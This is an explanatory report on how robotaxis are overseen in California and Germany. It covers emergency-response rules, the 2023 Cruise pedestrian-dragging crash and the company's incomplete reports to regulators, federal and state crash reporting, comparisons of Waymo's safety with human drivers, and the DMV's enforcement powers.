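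SB 1246 sets no ratio of staff to vehicles. According to the California Assembly, researchers Bogg and Birrell found that one person can effectively supervise about five to seven automated vehicles, and up to nine for short periods. They studied people who watch vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants respond to requests. When staff respond to requests, the number of cars likely to need help at once is a better guide to staffing than fleet size.

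A court may fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician. In the delayed-ambulance case, the city first called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. If that call had counted as a request for a technician, the penalty could not have applied until 5:58 p.m., 44 minutes after the ambulance set out.

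It is also unclear whether an official who is still on hold has made a request. Dispatchers would be wise to ask explicitly for a technician and to record when they asked and how long they were on hold first. A court can reduce or refuse the penalty because of circumstances beyond the company's control, and a company might argue that a citywide blackout qualifies.

From 2028, the DMV must also publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records that include technicians' response times and responses to officials' requests. The law does not expressly require companies to record how quickly they answer the phone. Existing rules require them to report how many minutes a car was immobilized, but that figure doesn't separate the time spent on hold from the time spent moving the car.

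Other states lack much of this. KQED reported that a bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require response plans and a 24-hour hotline for public officials, and create a process for geofencing.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires each autonomous vehicle to have a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve maneuvers for it. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone performs the role.

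The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops, proposes maneuvers and sends the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor approves one, the vehicle carries it out. If the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must promptly contact any passengers and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe.

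This person's daily work resembles that of a Waymo remote assistant, but German law gives the duties to an individual, while California gives them to the company and lets any suitably equipped employee answer. An investigator in Germany should therefore find it easier to establish who approved a maneuver or failed to respond.

German law does less to ensure that an officer gets a quick answer. The Act sets no equivalent of the 30-second limit and does not cap the number of vehicles one person can supervise. A supervisor responsible for 20 cars in a blackout would face the same backlog as a call center. German law also requires a vehicle that loses its connection to the supervisor to stop by itself in a minimal risk condition. This is sensible for one car, but if a cellular network failed across a city, many cars could stop at once, out of their supervisors' reach.

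## Preserving evidence and reporting after a crash

Once a crashed robotaxi is off the road, investigators must establish what it did and why. They have no driver to question, so they depend on recordings and remote staff, and the company under investigation usually controls access to both.

### What replaces a driver's statement

Investigators rely mainly on four kinds of evidence. Camera and sensor recordings show what happened around the car. System logs show how the software classified what it detected and which commands it issued. Remote-support audio captures what staff and responders told each other. The software version identifies the program that was driving the car, since the company may replace that program within days.

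An investigator who can't seize this material can send a preservation demand, a written notice telling the company not to delete or change it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How it can be lost | How to secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and sensor recordings | The car, then the company's servers | New data replaces old, or the company keeps only a short clip | Hold the car until someone has copied the data; request original files from every camera, with exact start and end times |
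| System logs | The car and the company | The car loses power or suffers damage before uploading them | Request the raw logs, the software needed to read them and an engineer to explain them |
| Remote-support audio | The company or its contractor, often in another state | Routine deletion; staff forget or leave | Send a preservation demand the same day, covering what staff saw as well as heard; interview them within days |
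| Software version | The company and the car | An update replaces it | Note the version before the car reconnects; have the company archive the software and the map it used |

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) later filed reports from two investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car's behavior. Cruise commissioned both investigations and supplied most of the evidence.

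At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her about three seconds later at nearly 19 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car braked to a stop but set off again within a tenth of a second. Its laser sensors detected only her raised leg just before the impact, and the software wrongly classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after this kind of side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, until a mismatch in its wheel speeds triggered a fault and it stopped.

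Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. The video showed that the car had moved again, but investigators needed the logs and the map to explain why.

### What Cruise's staff knew, hour by hour

The times below come from Quinn Emanuel's investigation.

- From about 9:40 p.m. Field staff arrive. One contractor sees a trail of blood and takes more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise tells him to bring his phone to a company building instead of posting the images to the usual chat channel.
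- By 11:30 p.m. Cruise raises the incident to its highest severity level and pages up to 200 more employees. Managers concentrate on correcting news reports that blame the robotaxi and leave out the Nissan.
- 12:16 a.m. Communications staff draft a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. They do not yet know that this is wrong.
- 2:14 a.m. A 45-second recording from nine cameras, which shows the dragging, becomes available. Nobody receives an alert, because the system sends one only after processing all of the car's data.
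- 3:45 a.m. An engineering director works out from remote-assistance data that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath. He posts this in a channel with 77 employees.
- 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. Managers and senior leaders discuss the dragging at two meetings. A link to the full recording goes out at 6:28.
- 12:05 and 12:40 p.m. Engineers present a chart of the car's movements. Senior leaders decide not to take the fleet off the road.

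Cruise knew about the dragging before it briefed any regulator, but some of the people who gave the briefings did not. Its communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement into the afternoon.

Nobody interviewed the remote assistants until October 10. According to notes of those interviews, one operator described seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. One declined to talk and the other never replied. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening. Interviewing the operators that night might have settled the question, and managers would have learned about the second movement hours earlier.

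### What each regulator saw

Cruise's staff planned to play the full recording, let "the video speak for itself" and then answer questions. They did not plan to bring up the dragging themselves. The engineering director played the video from his home computer, and his internet connection kept failing.

| Officials and time on October 3 | What they saw or heard | What Cruise left out |
|---|---|---|
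| Mayor's office, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both times) | Full recording, with connection problems | Any mention of the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | Recording that froze; the presenter also paused it after the impact and never restarted it | The second movement and the dragging; Cruise sent the full recording at 1:40 p.m. |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full recording, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Any mention of the dragging; Cruise uploaded the full recording on October 13 |
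| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A telephone summary; Cruise's employee said he offered the video, which the CPUC analyst denied in a sworn statement | The second movement and the dragging; Cruise sent the full recording on October 19 |
| City transportation, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full recording, up to six times, without interruption | Staff did not raise the dragging, but confirmed it when officials asked |

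The last meeting shows that officials could notice the second movement if the video played properly. But a regulator should not have to find the most important fact by watching a disturbing video over a bad connection. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency.

The DMV then asked for footage from nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the impact and ending when police told the remote assistant to disable the car. Cruise instead showed a six-camera version without the low front views, which showed the impact and dragging most clearly. DMV officials noticed the difference and insisted on the nine-camera version. Regulators should also keep their own copy of any video a company shows them, because a forensic review of the presenter's computer could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

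Police at the scene let Cruise take the car back to its own building instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Cruise did not have the full recording at that point, but impounding the car would have given the police control of the original recording.

The written record was also incomplete. Federal rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its first report to NHTSA. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, and two people who had attended the NHTSA briefing reviewed it. In the 10-day update, Cruise reported nothing new. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after General Motors urged it to.

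Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The same-day delivery of the full recording to NHTSA supports that conclusion. But notes from a preparatory meeting called the car's movement the "biggest issue", and employees said secondhand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had missed it. Quinn Emanuel also interviewed no regulators. An organized cover-up seems unlikely, but some staff knew that officials might have missed the dragging and still did not tell them.

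### The penalties and the end of the service

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations on October 24, 2023, citing both the car's behavior and the failure to disclose its second movement. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers.
- NHTSA opened a defect investigation on October 16, and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November to change how they responded to collisions. Under a consent order in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports.
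- The CPUC ordered Cruise in December 2023 to show why it should not face sanctions for withholding information. The possible fine was $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. The commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- The US Justice Department reached a deferred prosecution agreement with Cruise in November 2024. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

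The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company never regained permission to operate without a human driver, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for its driver-assistance system.

### The federal reporting duty

Cruise had to file its reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), in force at the time, gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it on June 16, 2025.

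The order covers manufacturers of vehicles and driving systems, and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. It counts even if the vehicle touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that the vehicle contributed to the crash.

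| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| A vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only) | Five calendar days after notice |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 (automated driving systems only) | 15th of the month after notice |
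| Damage is lower, but the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the month after notice |
| Important new information emerges about a crash with a five-day deadline | 15th of the month after the company learns of it |

"Notice" means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one has to report, unless another has materially different information. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

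Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest, apart from personal information. Companies must mark the specific words in the narrative that they want to withhold, and NHTSA can deny the request.

NHTSA ended the one-day deadline partly because it often did not follow up for several days, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Companies had also complained that the deadline required weekend staffing and increased errors. Under the current deadline, Cruise's first report would have been due on October 7, by which time hundreds of employees could have checked it. But the extra time would not have been enough to make the report complete, because Cruise's 10-day update still left out the dragging.

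The order does not cover a stall without a crash, so the robotaxis that blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout would need to be reported only if they also contributed to a collision.

### California's parallel duty

California used to require crash reports only from companies testing their cars. Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the DMV's narrative crash report, because its car was operating under a deployment permit.

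According to the California State Assembly, companies have had to send crash reports to the DMV under every type of permit since April 2026. They use the federal format and must keep using it even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They also report vehicle immobilizations, which covers part of what the federal order leaves out.

The DMV can request video of an incident and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. It can restrict a company's permit if the company ignores a preliminary request for information. These powers matter more than the reporting form, because an incomplete account would mislead a second agency as much as the first.

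### The 2026 renewal and its critics

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget to approve three more years of data collection under the order. The agency left the requirements unchanged and said it planned to turn them into a regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but objected to letting companies withhold the narrative, arguing that details of crashes on public roads should rarely be confidential. The Cruise case supports this argument, since the missing fact belonged in the narrative. NHTSA replied that federal law protects confidential business information and that it would keep reviewing what it could release.

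State officials worried about crashes that companies no longer have to report. If another vehicle hits a robotaxi and causes minor damage, the crash may not qualify for reporting, even if the robotaxi should have anticipated it. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argued that a pattern of such crashes could reveal a defect. NHTSA answered that minor collisions rarely produce useful leads. That may be true of individual reports, but the association was concerned about patterns across many of them.

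The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting requirement, exclude minor damage and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. It said NHTSA had underestimated the work because companies must review every crash they hear about, even those that turn out not to qualify. It also said that a requirement this broad should go through formal rulemaking. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers between human and system, which are rare in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

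Other commenters asked for independent checks of companies' reports. NHTSA refused, saying that checks would delay the information and that it already compares reports with police records, complaints and news coverage.

### What an independent investigation adds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate the companies involved. Unlike a law firm working for one of those companies, it can subpoena records and witnesses.

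In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed those programs to send crash data, according to Consumer Reports' summary of the findings. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of a crash in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

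A report could have met NHTSA's deadline without showing either delay, because the deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, but this does not address a company that has received no notice at all. The problem is probably smaller for robotaxis, whose operators monitor their fleets closely, but it could grow if people buy their own driverless cars.

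Independent investigators can also look beyond the vehicle. They traced a Waymo car's illegal pass of a school bus partly to a remote assistant's mistake. But their work is slow. The BlueCruise report appeared about two years after the crashes, so such investigations still depend on what someone preserved in the first few days.

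## Reading the robotaxi incident records

In June 2026 the California State Assembly summarized the federal crash reports. Companies had reported 927 crashes involving automated driving in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. Of all crashes reported since 2021, 1,352 were in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas.

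Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cleaned the federal files through August 2026 and counted 2,450 crashes, 241 of which had a recorded injury. Of the 2,450 crashes, 1,622 happened from January 2025 through August 2026, or about 970 a year, so the legislature's figure of 927 looks about right.

The crash total can rise without the cars getting worse, because they are driving more miles. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, and 271 million by June 2026. They covered more than four times as many miles in those 18 months as in all previous years, while the number of crashes across the industry roughly tripled.

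### Counting each crash once

The federal files contain reports, and one crash can produce several. Jang's count shrank at each step:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep crashes with automated driving confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| Remove parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 |
| Remove cases whose narratives show no crash, private property or manual driving | 2,450 |

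An updated report keeps its ID but gets a new version number, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Two companies could also report the same crash. General Motors duplicated Cruise's reports, and Transdev, which supplied Waymo's test drivers, duplicated some of Waymo's. The "Same Incident ID" field links most of these duplicates, and Jang had to merge only five more pairs by hand.

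The reporting threshold changed on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The current order excludes many minor collisions, so a drop in reports of them after that date may reflect the new threshold rather than a change in driving. Airbag deployments are easier to compare across the two periods because both versions of the order cover them. The older reports are in a separate archive that is easy to miss.

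Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, but Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

### What the reports leave out

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that nearly all the crash narratives they read contained redactions, and that some companies had withheld the whole text.

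The wording of the companies' crash narratives can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Jang had a language model read the narratives of those crashes, and it identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven. When the form's fixed fields cover the same point, they are safer evidence than the narrative.

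Towing is a poor guide to how severe a crash was. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took only the automated vehicle, and 159 in which a tow truck took the other party's vehicle. A fleet has to collect a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, whereas a person can often drive a dented car home.

Robotaxis are often standing still when something hits them. Teoh and colleagues studied 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, with and without a human supervisor on board. The automated vehicle had stopped in 429 crashes and was the striking vehicle in only 68. Jang estimated that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit someone else about 12 times for every 100 times someone hit them. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal.

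A robotaxi can contribute to being hit from behind, for example by braking hard for no good reason. NHTSA investigated Cruise over complaints of such braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. A robotaxi might also contribute to a crash in which nothing touches it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo car on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car from its comparison with human drivers, because police records also exclude such crashes for human-driven vehicles.

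The federal order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so nearly all comparisons with human drivers are about Waymo.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. The study covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

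The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes from 2023 in the same counties with traffic counts by hour and place. It is weighted to match where and when Waymo's cars drive.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate against the benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
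| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The weighting matters because Waymo's cars drive more often late at night and in dense areas, where people crash more. The weighting raised the benchmark to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the average human rate. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at roughly 69% to 75%.

Waymo's safety page, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. The page gives an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which would be about 74% without this correction. The reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is also 82%, but that figure has no such correction.

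Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provide the best independent check. They have submitted their study to a journal. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police, ignoring the company name on the door and any damage to expensive sensors. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries.

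In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain this. That seems likely, because Waymo (2025) noted that California's police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. Police are more likely to record injury crashes, and Waymo's San Francisco rate for those was 76% lower in the IIHS figures.

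However, the two human benchmarks for San Francisco are far apart, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's page and 1.27 from the IIHS. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use, while the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because it mixes two definitions and two areas, but Waymo still comes out ahead. The evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver is strong, though the exact percentage depends heavily on the benchmark.

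Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty when they crash. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with crashes involving human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

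Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that robotaxis had not been proven safer and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* pointed out that anyone can download the crash reports, in response to a related complaint that nobody outside the company has the raw data. Outside reviewers have occasionally found errors in these reports. A more serious problem is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives as well as a sober professional. Waymo says no public data would allow a proper comparison with taxi drivers.

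### Working out a rate

The IIHS figures make a good worked example. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police, in 49.957 million miles:

64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Chance alone would make this rate vary from one period to the next. For a count *N* that is not too small, dividing and multiplying the rate by *e*^(1.96 ÷ √*N*) gives a rough 95% interval. With 64 crashes, that factor is 1.278, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.64.

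The human rate was 4.06. Dividing Waymo's figures by it gives a ratio of 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 60% to 75% lower. The human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes, so chance hardly affects it.

The interval does not cover mistakes in deciding which crashes to count, and these can matter much more:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
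|---|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash in the study | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly worth reporting to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely worth reporting | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares every crash Waymo reported, however minor, with only the human-driver crashes reported to police, which are less than half of all human-driver crashes.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's own vehicles, so the right human comparison is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile driven. Another common mistake is to use the number of crashes per mile instead. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and each vehicle contributes miles to the total. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

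### Why deaths say little so far

In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes.

The federal reports listed two deaths by June 2026. Suppose that both involved driverless Waymo cars, in separate crashes. Two is fewer than the six fatal crashes expected at the human rate, but the exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes six. If Waymo's cars had the human fatal crash rate, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. A third fatal crash would raise that figure to 15%, so the conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower is not firm.

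The human benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo found that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected under its benchmark. The interval for a count of three reaches only 8.8, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. The gap between two deaths and an expected six is too small to support a similarly strong claim.

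Small numbers can also mislead in the other direction. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. They based the comparison on three Waymo crashes and 16 in New York (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). In one of the three, a Tesla driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light, killing someone, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" but still wants more miles of driving data and a comparison with professional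 drivers.

### Tesla and Zoox

Readers cannot calculate a crash rate for either company's driverless cars from the public record, because neither company publishes the mileage. The companies' crash reports can show what happened in individual cases and whether a type of crash recurs.

An analyst reading Tesla's entries has to check which system was engaged. The same federal order covers crashes of customers' cars with Level 2 driver assistance, and the Model Y is both a family car and a robotaxi. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a tracker that matches federal reports to robotaxi models, lists four Tesla crashes from July 2026. All four involved driver assistance, at speeds of 43 to 73 miles per hour, in places such as Grandy, North Carolina, so they are not evidence about Tesla's robotaxis.

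Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, and Teoh and colleagues judged 10 of them definitely or possibly worth reporting to police. None counted as driverless, so they are poor evidence about Zoox's current service. More recent entries include both its purpose-built robotaxi and Toyota Highlander test cars. The robotaxi in the tracker's July entry was standing still in Austin.

California's April 2026 rules now require companies to report their total miles to the DMV under both testing and deployment permits. If the DMV publishes those figures by company and separates driverless miles from supervised ones, outsiders could start to calculate incident rates for more than one fleet.

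### Blocked ambulances and the new immobilization reports

The federal order does not cover stalls without a crash, so the San Francisco blackout could have added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, even though an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Obstructions can increase as crashes decrease. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer things but block more lanes. A fleet could have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still delay more ambulances.

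Until 2026 the DMV learned of stalled cars only from social media and news reports. Some of the reported stops lasted for hours. Most happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, so San Francisco's transportation authority warned in January 2023 that 911 calls probably captured only a fraction of the total.

For each vehicle immobilization, California now requires companies to report:

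- how many minutes the car stood there before someone drove it, on site or remotely
- what the company tried before that
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or responder
- whether it interfered with an active emergency scene
- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether other cars from the same company were immobilized at the same time
- the speed limit on that road

This is a big improvement, but the definition of an immobilization leaves out any car that eventually drives on by itself. Applied to the incidents in Austin and San Francisco, it would have these results:

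| Event | Would it count as an immobilization? |
|---|---|
| Nueces Street, Austin: an officer drove the car away | Yes, if the car could not have continued by itself |
| Guadalupe Street, Austin: cars moved after responders contacted remote staff | Only if staff drove them remotely; advice to the car would not count |
| San Francisco blackout: at least 63 cases in which someone retrieved a car | Yes, for cars in a traffic lane |
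| San Francisco blackout: more than 1,500 stops that ended when the car drove on | No |

A company could therefore report few immobilizations even if its cars often hold up traffic for several minutes. Whether a stop counts may also depend on how the company distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance.

The form records how long the car stood still, but not how long it delayed the ambulance. An ambulance might lose 10 minutes to a car that blocks the road for an hour, or to one that moves off by itself and never appears in the reports. To measure the harm, a city has to match the companies' reports with its own dispatch records and ask its crews to log every robotaxi that gets in their way.

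## Citing, penalizing and prosecuting when there is no driver

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, the state's substitute for a traffic ticket. The notice goes to the manufacturer, meaning the company that holds the permit.

### From the officer to the regulator

The procedure for a traffic stop is in California's deployment rules and in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry.

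1. An officer sees an apparent violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance and stops the car. The officer may tell the remote staff that a notice is coming.
2. The officer fills in the form, which must confirm that automated driving was engaged and give the alleged violation, date, time, location and license plate.
3. The officer leaves the form where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
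4. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving appeared to endanger someone.
5. The DMV can ask for more evidence, including sensor data, the system's steering and braking commands, and audio and video of the stop.

An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car has 72 hours from the incident to send copies to the company and the DMV.

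An officer may find it hard to confirm that automated driving was engaged. An empty driver's seat does not prove it, because a remote driver might have been steering. The officer may have to take the remote staff's word for it.

The California State Assembly criticized the procedure because police do not have to give the DMV a copy of the notice, but this is true only of traffic stops. The DMV's memo may add to the confusion because it mentions the copy that the officer gives the company but omits the copy that the regulation requires the officer to give the DMV.

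For traffic stops, the criticism is fair. The only copy of the notice might be in the glove compartment of the accused company's car. A company that fails to forward a notice risks its permit, but the DMV would first have to learn that the notice existed. The rules also do not say whether a company "receives" a notice when the officer leaves it in the car or when an employee finds it. Police departments could solve both problems by sending the DMV a copy of every notice, and the rules do not prohibit this.

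The Assembly's other complaint was that the notice has no set penalty. The rules contain no fine, and no number of notices automatically leads to a suspension. But a notice lets the DMV demand an explanation, a list of similar incidents and the software version, and the DMV can restrict the permit of a company that does not respond. Repeated violations could also help the DMV show that a fleet poses an unreasonable risk. The DMV has discretion over all of this, so neither the company nor the public can tell in advance what penalty ten red-light violations would bring.

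Parking is different, because a city can ticket a parked car without knowing who drove it. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo therefore pays when its cars park illegally, but there is no set fine when they drive through a red light.

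The parking tickets also suggest that small fines do little to change a fleet's behavior. Waymo received about 11 tickets a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026. The fleet was growing, so each car may not have parked illegally more often, but the fines did not stop the practice. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's violations were for parking in tow-away zones (Popa, 2026, *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*).

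### Restricting part of a fleet

The DMV has more power over a company through its permit. Until April 2026, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit, and the Assembly counted only two companies that the DMV had acted against, Pony.AI and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

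The new rules add intermediate steps. The DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit where and in what conditions they drive, shorten their hours or require a person on board. It can also limit their speed, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| | Action after notice | Immediate action |
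|---|---|---|
| Possible grounds | Misleading information, an ignored request for information, a breach of the deployment rules, or an unreasonable risk | An imminent hazard, a misrepresentation about safety, or an open federal recall of the driving system |
| When it starts | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Hearing | Before the action starts, if the company asks within 10 days | Within 21 days of a request, which the company must make within five days; the action stays in force meanwhile |
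| How it ends | The company satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem | The same |

The DMV's director, or an officer the director appoints from the department's staff, conducts the hearing, so the department that imposed the restriction also rules on the company's challenge.

Waymo's freeway service soon tested these powers:

- May 18, 2026. Waymo cars drive into active construction zones. Waymo pauses its freeway rides, and restrictions and corrective measures follow.
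- June. Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Its federal filing describes more than a dozen incursions. Freeway rides resume later in the year.
- November 5. Three Waymo cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- November 6. A Waymo car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerves in front of it.
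- November 11. The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".
- November 17. The order becomes public. By then, Waymo has suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

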